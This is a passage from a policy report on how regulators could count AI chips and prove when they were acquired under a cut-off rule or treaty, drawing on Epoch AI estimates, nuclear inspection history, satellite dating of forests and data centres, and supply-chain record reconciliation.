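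Some of this tracing is loose. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, without applying legal tests, and in some cases attributes a jointly owned cluster to the best-known partner. It credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. It also does not try to record where each owner keeps its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, in a separate survey of large data centres, had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total.

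Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so it omits the hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design that Meta has deployed. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that sales have grown so fast that the old ones hardly affect the total. A regulator would need to be stricter about retired chips, since an owner could report chips as scrapped and then sell them. It would have to see the chips destroyed, or at least get their serial numbers from whoever destroyed them.

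Dozens of smaller companies that rent out AI chips probably own much of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the last row. Some of these companies are backed by governments that want AI capacity at home. The row also includes Tesla, which has said it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s in September 2025. Some of the rest is in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents there in 2024 and 2025, and assumes that they did not get them from the biggest American buyers. If so, smuggled chips could make up 9% to 48% of the row.

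Investigators find such chips by comparing records that should agree. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Investigators can also compare a single company's orders with the chips in its data centres. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia.

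Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this remainder as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but a regulator should not rely heavily on that bound.

The bound holds only if the production total is right and the known owners are not hiding any of their chips. A company that openly bought two million chips could still keep 50,000 of them at an undisclosed location.

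An October 2026 analysis of customs records and domestic production, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, found that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The ownership data gave Chinese companies a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and one counts chips by country and the other by owner, but smuggling could explain much of the gap. Adding the smuggling estimate to the 1.12 million would raise China's share of the 2025 stock to between 7% and 13%.

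### How much a small error matters

Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 times in either direction from the central estimate. Errors for different chip models and quarters should partly cancel, so the world total is probably more accurate. Suppose it is accurate to within 5%.

A 5% error on a stock of 20.2 million is about one million H100-equivalents, or a hundred clusters of 10,000. Even the most careful count of the world's chips therefore can't show whether one company acquired one cluster before or after the cut-off.

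The same percentage error can hide fewer chips in a smaller count. For a company with 50,000 chips, a 5% error is 2,500 chips, so a late purchase of 10,000 would stand out. A regulator would therefore do better to draw up a separate balance for each owner and chip model, and use the world total mainly to see how many chips are missing overall.

Uncertainty about the date can affect a baseline more than uncertainty about the count. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were running, assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and operation. Those figures imply sales of about 4 million in the last quarter, or 1.3 million a month. If the baseline's records could be off by a month, the error would be between 6% and 7% of the stock, more than the 5% error in the count. Sales averaged about 44,000 a day, so a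 10,000-chip cluster represents less than six hours of sales.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. At that rate, about 3.3 million H100-equivalents would be added in one month at the end of 2026. Google's chips fit the trend. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 800,000 a year earlier.

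If chip sales grow by a steady factor of 2.5 a year, the month before any cut-off date accounts for about 7% of all chips sold up to that date (1 − 2.5^(−1/12)). A later cut-off leaves more chips in doubt, but the percentage stays the same.

The baseline also depends on which event counts as acquisition. If a rule exempted chips delivered by the end of 2025, the baseline would be 20 million, a quarter larger than the 16 million if it exempted only chips already in use. "Delivered" is itself ambiguous, because Nvidia often delivers chips to a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI counts the sale at that point, although the final owner may have to wait for its machines. For CoreWeave, Epoch AI separately estimated that the company had 852,000 H100-equivalents in its possession at the end of 2025 and 781,000 running.

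### Estimating a rival's stock

The United States and China would each want to check the other's baseline chip count before agreeing to limit or destroy chips. People who have considered such a deal disagree about how well they could do this. Optimists think intelligence agencies could easily estimate the count to within 5%. They expect neither country to start hiding chips in earnest until fairly late, so ordinary business records should exist, and each government could share its records during negotiations to convince the other.

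Sceptics note that SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production differ by 50%, and they doubt that intelligence agencies will do better than independent analysts in the next few years. Disclosing production records may not help much either. China and the United States could each reasonably distrust records from the other's chip makers, and they might have little time to resolve the disagreement.

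How accurate the count must be depends on how deep the cuts are. Suppose two countries agree to destroy 90% of their chips, but one misses 5% of the other's stock. The other country then keeps the 10% it was allowed plus the uncounted 5%, which is 50% more than the deal intended.

Uncertainty about Huawei's sales only partly supports the sceptics, because it affects estimates of China's stock much more than estimates of the world's. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei sold about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. An error of 50% in that figure would be 265,000, which is only 1.3% of the world's stock but 24% of the 1.12 million attributed to China. Smuggling makes China's total even less certain. Including Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips puts the total between 1.4 and 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 30% either side of the midpoint. Intelligence agencies may have sources that the public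 lacks, but those sources would have to be very good to reduce the uncertainty from 30% to 5%.

China would find the American stock of chips easier to estimate, because most of it belongs to five listed companies that publish accounts. Chinese analysts would still have to convert dollar figures into chip counts, as Epoch AI does.

### Declarations under a treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant for countries that don't trust each other, and combines both ways of counting. Holders would have to report their chips. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would check the reports against supply-chain records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers, and could demand inspections of suspicious sites. The United States and China could each verify the other's compliance independently.

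Suppose a distributor's records show that it sold 64 H100s to a university. That is four times the treaty's limit for an unmonitored site, so the university should have reported them. If it hasn't, investigators can start there. If the university says it resold the chips, investigators can ask for the buyer's name and continue the search with the buyer.

The authorities would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if such tracking works, the search for hidden chips only has to succeed once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach hidden sites afterwards. Similarly, a regulator enforcing a cut-off date has to establish the baseline only once, because any chip that leaves a factory after that date is new.

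The 16-chip limit complicates the count, however. If 100,000 universities, hospitals and small companies each had one eight-chip server, they could lawfully keep 800,000 chips outside monitored facilities. That is close to the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for, so investigators looking only at the total could not tell whether the missing chips were in small servers or a hidden cluster. They would need sellers to report small sales as well as large ones.

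A declaration for a cut-off date would need more detail than one designed only to locate chips. Holders would have to list each chip's serial number and the date of its acquisition event, and all report their holdings as of the same moment. If one site reported its chips on Monday and another on Friday, a truckload that moved from the first to the second on Wednesday would be counted twice.

The rules would also have to specify who declares a chip when several companies have a claim to it. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or partly own the site, Oracle reportedly buys the computing hardware, and OpenAI uses it. If all of them declared the same chips, the baseline would count those chips several times, and if each left the declaration to the others, the baseline would omit them.

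### How nuclear inspectors tested first declarations

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same task. When a country without nuclear weapons joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an initial report of its nuclear material. Inspectors can check the listed material by visiting and measuring it, but finding out whether the list is complete is much harder.

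South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and submitted its report that autumn. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them, which President F. W. de Klerk admitted only in March 1993. To test the report, inspectors used years of operating records from the pilot enrichment plant to calculate how much enriched uranium it could have produced, then compared the result with the amount declared. Their early calculations showed an apparent discrepancy, but after more work they concluded that the declaration was consistent with the plant's records, given the uncertainties.

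The IAEA's check in South Africa was a supply-side balance like the ones Epoch AI draws up for chips, but the inspectors had the factory's own records, could question the people who had run it, and had a government that wanted them to succeed. A chip regulator would need similar access to TSMC and Nvidia. It could then get a more accurate count than the IAEA did, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers and their manufacturers know exactly how many they have shipped. Uranium and plutonium come in bulk, so every measurement has some error. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Epoch AI's figures are uncertain mostly because it doesn't have the manufacturers' records.

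North Korea's report, submitted in May 1992, said that the country had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples and used radioactive decay to date the separation. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. If *R* is the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 in a sample, the time since separation is approximately

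*t* = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + *R*) years.

A ratio of 0.10, for example, means that somebody separated the plutonium about two years earlier. The North Korean samples pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991, which contradicted the country's declaration. The IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea had put the waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was wrong, but they could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

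A regulator has no physical test for when a chip was purchased, because nothing in the chip resets when it is sold. The same is true of plutonium. Its americium ratio shows when it was separated, which corresponds to a chip's manufacture, and later changes of ownership do not affect the ratio.

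## How data centres can be dated from outside, compared with forests

Selling a chip leaves no mark on it, but a regulator can use satellite photographs to date the clearing of a forest years later. The EU Deforestation Regulation depends on this. It covers seven commodities (cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soy and wood) and many products made from them. Companies may not sell these in the EU if they come from land that lost its forest after 31 December 2020. The EU adopted the regulation in 2023, so the cut-off date is retroactive by more than two years.

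### How the forest cut-off works

A company that imports cocoa has to file a statement with the coordinates of the land where farmers grew it. For any plot larger than four hectares, the company must give the outline. Officials, or the company's own staff, can then look up satellite images of the plot from before and after the cut-off.

Satellite images set an earliest and a latest possible date for the clearing of a plot. If a plot has trees on 12 March 2021 and is bare on 2 April, somebody cleared it between those days, after the EU's cut-off date of 31 December 2020, and the EU will not accept cocoa from it. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and the American Landsat archive goes back to 1972. Cloud can hide a tropical plot for months, but this matters only if the gap between clear images includes the cut-off date.

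The EU has twice postponed the regulation's effective date without moving the cut-off date. Large companies originally had to comply from 30 December 2024. An amendment of December 2025 changed this to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies, and gave most of the smallest ones until 30 June 2027. A company that checks a plot on 30 December 2026 will be looking back six years, but it will have lost no evidence to the delay, since the images from 2020 still exist.

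To help companies, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has mapped the world's forests as they stood in 2020, in squares 10 metres wide. In *GFC2020*, Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026) explain how they made the second version. They combined existing satellite maps to find all land that had trees, or had lost them to logging or fire and could regrow them. They then removed trees that the regulation does not count as forest, such as those in orchards, rubber plantations and city parks, and most trees under five metres tall. Finally, they removed patches smaller than half a hectare.

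To test the map, experts looked at detailed images of 21,752 sample points around the world and decided whether each was forest. After weighting the results by area, Bourgoin and colleagues estimated that the map was 91.5% accurate. It overestimates the amount of forest because 18% of the area it marks as forest is something else, while it misses only 8.2% of the real forest.

The first kind of error can hurt innocent farmers, because cocoa and coffee often grow under taller trees that look like forest from above. The map wrongly marked about 20% of the sample points with farm trees as forest, and many of these errors were in Cameroon. A farmer who planted cocoa under shade trees in 2010 could therefore appear in 2027 to have cleared forest after 2020. With the second kind of error, someone who clears a forest that is missing from the map appears to be using old farmland. The errors also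 vary by continent. In Africa, 24.6% of the mapped forest was not forest, and in Oceania the map missed 25% of the actual forest.

Experts don't always agree about an image either. When a second group looked at 4,000 of the points, its answers matched the first group's 92.8% of the time. The 4,000 included every point the first group had found doubtful, so agreement on a typical point is probably higher.

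*Assessing the Suitability of Available Global Forest Maps as Reference Tools* (2025) identified 21 public maps that companies might use and concluded that checks based on maps remain "technically limited and uncertain". The Commission's map is not legally binding. It is best used to pick out the plots that need a closer look. Someone can then examine the underlying images or ask the farmer for dated photographs.

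Researchers have kept improving the 2020 forest map. *Mapping Global Forest Cover of the Year 2020* gave a preliminary accuracy of 76% for the first version, but used a different set of sample points, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. A third version followed in November 2025, and *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) found it more accurate than the second. Researchers can keep correcting the map because they can go back to the old images, but they cannot now photograph the inside of a warehouse as it was in 2020.

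The Amazon Soy Moratorium shows what this kind of monitoring can achieve. In July 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the main soy traders in Brazil agreed not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after that month. They later moved the date to July 2008, which excused two years of clearing. Monitors used satellite images to find new clearings and check whether soy was growing on them. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs et al., 2015) found that nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon in the two years before the agreement had replaced forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1%.

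Brazil was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly in those years, so the moratorium wasn't the only cause of the fall in deforestation. Heilmayr and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium Reduced Deforestation*, tried to isolate its effect and estimated that it prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade, give or take 9,000.

The moratorium's weakness was that it applied to fields rather than whole farms, so a farmer could clear forest for cattle and go on selling soy from the next field. Gibbs and colleagues counted at least 627 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso that had cleared forest illegally, while the traders had excluded only 115 for growing soy on newly cleared land. In January 2026, after Mato Grosso withdrew tax benefits from participating companies, the main traders' association said it was leaving the agreement, even though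 satellites could still date the clearings.

### Dating a building

Data centres take up a lot of land, and Epoch AI dates them using much the same method as for forests. Its researchers hear about sites from news reports, company announcements, permit files and other databases, then study satellite images. They often look first for cleared land. In one case, they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared ground, and recognised the buildings on it because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

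Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used them to study how much vegetation construction has removed around the largest American sites. Later stages need sharper images. Epoch AI counts the fans on cooling units using images it buys, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

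Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation, where power from the grid enters the site. Each appears at a different stage of construction, so a series of images can show how far construction had progressed by a given date.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows one site in this way, using images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2. The developer Khazna was building a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each. The table compares the images with Khazna's announcements.

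| Date | What the images show | What Khazna announced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units | Nothing yet |
| 14–15 October 2024 | The outline of the site and disturbed ground | Work has started; the site will be operating by the third quarter of 2025 |
| 3 April 2025 | Foundations still incomplete | |
| 21 April 2025 | | Steel structures complete; first phase due in December 2026 |
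| 28 May–10 June 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over the foundation layer | |
| 22 August 2025 | Steel nearing completion; the eastern end still bare | |
| 13 November 2025 | Roof well advanced | |

Khazna's first announcement matches the image from the day before. Its claim about the steel was about four months early, unless the company meant something else by "steel structures". The images from May to August can prove this, but the image of 3 April can't on its own, because it was taken 18 days before the claim. Khazna probably just wanted good publicity. A company seeking an exemption would have a stronger reason to announce progress early, so a regulator should give announcements little weight.

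If a rule exempted chips installed by 30 June 2025, no chip in the 100 MW Ajman building would qualify. An image from 22 August shows the building was still an unfinished steel frame, so nobody could have installed chips there by the cut-off. An inspector could establish this without seeing any serial numbers.

If the rule went by delivery date, the image would not show whether the chips met the cut-off, since they could have been in storage elsewhere. The image also would not help with a cut-off at the end of 2027, because the building should be finished by then and its age will not show whether a particular chip arrived before or after the cut-off.

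### Permits, power and cooling

Permit files can fill gaps between images. In the United States, a data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often lists the number and size of the generators, the number of buildings and the owner. The listed owner may be a holding company, however. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that developers hide behind such companies for as long as they can, and that Meta used one called Wildcat LLC.

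A permit records a plan that may change. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. The date of a permit also does not prove that work started later. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs taken by April 2025 showed 35, so 20 had been installed without permission.

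The date of a grid connection is more useful, because the local utility usually has no stake in an exemption. The Memphis utility said in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW at Colossus and would probably get another 150 MW that autumn. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 MW for every thousand H100s, so the grid supply in May could have run about 150,000. If xAI had claimed an exemption for 200,000 H100s running in May, the grid supply would have been too small for about 50,000 of them. But the turbines were supplying power too, so the regulator would have had to add their output before rejecting any part of the claim.

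Cooling equipment gives another estimate of a site's capacity, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the power available to the computers as

IT power = (number of cooling units × capacity of each unit) / cooling overhead

where the overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, Epoch AI's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out at about 212 MW.

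Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, if it has identified the equipment correctly. When its researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external cooling.

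A rough capacity estimate can still show that a claim is too large. Suppose a company seeks an exemption for 50,000 H100s that it says were running at one site by 30 June, but an image from 1 July shows enough cooling for only about 20 MW. Even if the true capacity was 1.4 times that estimate, or 28 MW, the site could have run only about 28,000 H100s, so at least 22,000 of the chips were probably not running there.

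Enough cooling equipment for 50 MW would not prove the company's claim, because the equipment might not have been in use. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, gives an example in its blog post *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*. A 50 MW building had reportedly started up in October 2025 and all its cooling units were in place, but thermal images from a drone showed that they were cold. SynMax concluded that the building had no power yet.

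Thermal images from space may make such checks easier. In March 2026, the satellite company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which can produce thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. A warm roof on a particular day would show that some equipment was running by then, but not what the equipment was. Thermal images this sharp also have no long archive for a regulator to consult, unlike ordinary satellite photographs.

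Without such images, researchers may have to rely on what the owner says. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes notes in which Epoch AI concludes that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips are operational at one site, because the turbines look connected, there is little construction around them, and Elon Musk had posted about the chips. A chief executive's posts would be weak evidence if the company needed to prove when its chips started running.

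### Why a dated building does not date its chips

The comparison with forests fails for the chips inside a data centre. A plot of land can't move, so its coordinates identify what a forest regulation covers, but a data centre's coordinates identify only a place where chips may have been for some time. Ten thousand H100s fit into 1,250 ordinary servers, which a company could move in a few dozen lorry-loads without changing how the building looks from above. If the company sold the chips to another tenant and left them in place, nothing visible would change.

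Foresters have a milder version of this problem. The EU regulation also covers some damage to forests that remain forests, such as replacing natural woodland with a plantation. This is harder to detect than clearing because there are trees before and after. The Commission published a preliminary map of forest types in December 2024 to help, but NCASI criticised it in *Accuracy Assessment of the Preliminary Global Forest* (2025) for lacking accuracy figures. A plantation looks different from a natural forest in a good enough image, but new chips in an old hall are under the same roof as the ones they replaced.

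The building may also be much older than any chip in it. Colossus occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory, so an investigator would have to date the substations and cooling equipment instead of the roof. Even that equipment may predate the chips. In 2024 the Bitcoin miner Core Scientific began converting some of its sites, which already had buildings and a large power supply, to host CoreWeave's AI chips.

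Suppose an owner had 10,000 H100s running in a 10 MW hall before the cut-off and later replaced them with B200s. A B200 uses roughly 1.4 times as much power as an H100, so the hall would hold about 7,000 of them, but each supplies about 2.5 times as much computing power. The owner would now have 17,500 H100-equivalents, with no change to the building or its electricity use. Even perfect records of the building and its electricity use up to the cut-off date would support an exemption only for the original H100s, not for the B200s that replaced them.

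Epoch AI's forecast for Omaha may involve something similar. *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Computing power would therefore grow about 4.5-fold while electrical power grew by only two-thirds. To achieve this only by adding chips, Google would need new ones that supply over five times as much computing power per megawatt as the present mix. Otherwise, it would also have to replace some of the old chips. Satellites could show the additional cooling equipment, but not the replacements.

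An investigator also has to avoid circular reasoning. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from the date the site opened and the chips its owner was buying a quarter earlier. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data centre operating by the second quarter of 2025 contains B200s. This is sensible for estimating the world's computing power, but an investigator couldn't use the result to prove that Microsoft bought those chips in early 2025, because the method assumes it.

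A building's construction date shows only the earliest date that chips could have been installed there, but they could have arrived at any time afterwards. Satellite evidence is therefore far more useful to a regulator disputing an exemption than to a company claiming one.

The comparison with forests holds if the rule is about the building. For example, a moratorium could exempt data centres that had foundations, or a roof, on 1 January, and the image archive would settle most cases, as it does for cocoa plots. However, the rule would need to define the site. Epoch AI counts buildings with the same operator or hardware owner as one data centre if they are less than about 10 kilometres apart. Under that definition, a company with one finished building could put up five more nearby and claim that all six belonged to an exempt site.

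### Sites too small to find

The discussion so far assumes that the investigator knows where the data centre is. A company claiming an exemption will normally give the data centre's address, but one hiding chips it bought after the cut-off will not, so the regulator also has to find unknown sites.

Epoch AI's survey covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%), up from the 15% it reported in November 2025. The survey concentrates on large sites that began operating in 2024 or later, so it would include few of the buildings relevant to a regulator with a cut-off at the end of 2023.

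A computer can search more land than a team of analysts. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier that detects data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. It missed the four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are invisible. A classifier that could find half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites. If there were 20, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

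However, there are physical reasons to expect a limit near that size. Smaller sites use more ordinary cooling equipment, as the table shows.

| H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small packaged units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

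A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, and ten thousand need only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is suspicious.

Electricity records can help because AI chips often run day and night, while most offices and shops use much less power at night. But many other 10 MW customers also have a steady load, including aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, most of which may be unrelated to AI. A 0.1 MW site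 would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

The same records are more useful at a known site. If a meter shows that a hall's load rose from almost nothing to 8 MW during one week in May, the operator must have switched something on that week. But a steady load before and after the cut-off would not rule out a swap like the one from H100s to B200s. The utility also has to be willing to share its records, and a hostile government could forbid it from doing so.

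All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. An owner could generate power on site to avoid the utility's meters, or put the chips underground. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment might confirm an underground site, but only if someone already suspected the location and placed them nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Even the smallest of these would be 625 times the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

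A company could make chips bought after the cut-off even harder to find by splitting them up. If it divided 10,000 of them among ten sites, each site's cooling system would be no more noticeable than a hospital's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training will allow many data centres to work together like a single one. Partly for this reason, it recommends following chips through the supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers".

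## Proving acquisition from purchase, customs and deployment records

Selling, shipping or installing a server nearly always creates a record. When a company claims that it had 1,000 servers by a cut-off date, an auditor can compare the company's own files with those of the seller, the carrier, the customs office and the data-centre owner. These outside records are useful because the company can easily change its own files but would need accomplices in several businesses and a government office to change the others.

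### One server from factory to rack

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer builds an eight-chip server in March and sells it to a cloud company in Malaysia, which rents space for it in another company's data centre. The table lists the records that would normally exist for the server.

| Date | Record | Who keeps it | Does it give the serial number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Hosting contract | Data-centre owner, cloud company | No |
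| 3 March | Production record | Manufacturer | Yes |
| 20 March | Invoice | Seller, cloud company | Sometimes |
| 24 March | Packing list | Seller, carrier, cloud company | Often |
| 25 March | Air waybill | Carrier | No |
| 27 March | Customs entry | Customs office, importer | Rarely |
| 30 March | Receiving report | Warehouse | Sometimes |
| 2 April | Warranty registration | Manufacturer | Yes |
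| 14 April | Asset register | Cloud company | Yes |
| 1 May | First bill for space and power | Data-centre owner, cloud company | No |

The asset register is the only record that the cloud company entirely controls. But some cloud companies own their warehouses and data centres, so their own staff write the receiving report and no outside party bills them for space.

Several documents can also repeat a single mistake or lie. A customs broker usually fills in the import entry from the seller's invoice and packing list, so if the invoice is false, all three will agree. The carrier weighs the cargo independently of these documents. *Nvidia Blackwell Tech Used At China Site Tied To Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by NDTV Profit, reports that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. If a waybill lists ten of these racks at three tonnes in total, the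 cargo was probably something else.

Government filings can have dependable dates even when their contents are doubtful. US exporters must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves. They write the description themselves, but the government's computer supplies the date and issues a number when it accepts the filing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that BIS and the customs service can consult these filings, though the public can't.

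A warranty may start when the manufacturer ships the server or when a buyer registers it, so the auditor has to find out which. The hosting contract is weak evidence of acquisition because companies rent space before they have hardware to put in it. The first electricity bill is better evidence because it shows that something in the rented space was running.

Data-centre owners have had little reason to find out what their tenants install. In a Mondaq article (2026), a law firm advises them to know which AI chips they host and who owns those chips, because US export controls can make them liable for hosting restricted ones. An owner that followed this advice by keeping a dated list of serial numbers would have some of the best available evidence of when the chips were acquired.

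The cloud company may not have such a list itself, because US rules on export records do not cover inventory logs. BIS does require these logs from "validated end users", the data centres it approves in advance to receive chips. These data centres must also report to BIS twice a year.

### Matching serial numbers

The auditor's main task is reconciliation, which means comparing lists that ought to agree and explaining every difference. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes tracing a random sample of chips through the whole set of documents. Sampling suits documents that a person has to read. If 40 of 1,000 servers have false dates, a random sample of 50 has an 88% chance of including at least one. But a computer can compare complete lists of serial numbers in seconds, so the auditor should match all of those.

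Suppose a rule exempts servers delivered by 30 June, and a company claims the exemption for 1,000 servers. The auditor gets the seller's shipping list, the warehouse's delivery records and the company's asset register. For 917 servers, all three agree on a delivery date of 30 June or earlier. The records for the other 83 don't match.

| Servers | The mismatch | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
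| 31 | The seller doesn't recognise the numbers | Staff copied the number of the metal case; the correct numbers match deliveries in May | Exempt |
| 26 | The register gives 30 June, the warehouse 3 July | The seller shipped them on 24 June and they arrived late | Not exempt |
| 12 | The seller shipped them in August | They replaced servers that arrived in April and broke | Depends on the rule for replacements |
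| 9 | The seller sold them to another company | The claimant has a reseller's invoice from May, but no carrier has a record of the delivery | Undecided |
| 5 | Neither the seller nor the manufacturer has any record of them | Nothing | Unproven |

The company has proved its claim for 948 servers, or 7,584 chips. The nine resold servers may well be genuine, since the reseller could have delivered them itself, and its bank records might help. The five servers whose numbers are missing from the manufacturer's list look more suspicious. Somebody may have put false labels on servers that arrived in September, but the list may also be incomplete, and a missing number does not show when the company acquired the server.

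Honest mistakes should be scattered through the year. If 25 of the 31 copying errors involved servers with delivery dates in the last week of June, the auditor would have good reason to recheck that week's paperwork.

The auditor should also check the seller's list for servers missing from the company's claim. For example, the seller may have delivered another 40 in the spring that the company has not mentioned. If the company resold them, the buyer may be claiming them, so the auditor should check that no serial number appears in two companies' claims.

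The lists used to match servers should also include each chip's serial number, because an owner can replace the chips inside a server. A server delivered in April might later contain chips made in October. An operator can read the chips' serial numbers with Nvidia's standard software.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates the effectiveness of document checks as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind complicated company structures. According to the paper, the checks alone would work only against people of low to moderate sophistication.

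### Proving that a file is as old as it looks

An auditor may have to rely on a spreadsheet that the company says it made several years earlier, on 30 June. The date on the file doesn't prove this, since anyone can change a computer's clock. But the company can prove the file existed on 30 June if it published a cryptographic hash of it that day.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 64 characters. Changing one digit in a serial number gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The company can therefore publish the hash on 30 June and keep the inventory secret. If it produces the inventory two years later, anybody can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that this exact file existed by 30 June.

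The company has to publish the hash somewhere it can't alter later. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a way to time-stamp digital documents in 1991, and Surety, the company they founded, began printing a hash in the *New York Times* every week in 1995. A regulator's public register would work just as well.

To show that the file is not older than it should be, the company can include a number that nobody could have predicted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, runs a "randomness beacon" that publishes a new random number every minute. Suppose *L* is the inventory, *v* is the public number and *s* is a secret random number the company chooses. It publishes

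*h* = H(*L*, *v*, *s*),

where H is the hash function. The secret number stops competitors from guessing the inventory and testing their guesses, which might otherwise be possible because serial numbers follow patterns. If *v* appeared at noon on 29 June and *h* appeared in print on 30 June, the company must have put the file together between those times.

None of this proves that the inventory is accurate. Suppose the seller tells the company in June the serial numbers of the 26 servers that will arrive on 3 July. If the company adds them to its inventory and publishes the hash on 30 June, the inventory will be correctly dated but false. The auditor would discover this only from the warehouse's records. The public number also doesn't prove that anyone counted the servers that day, because the company could add the number to a list made in January.

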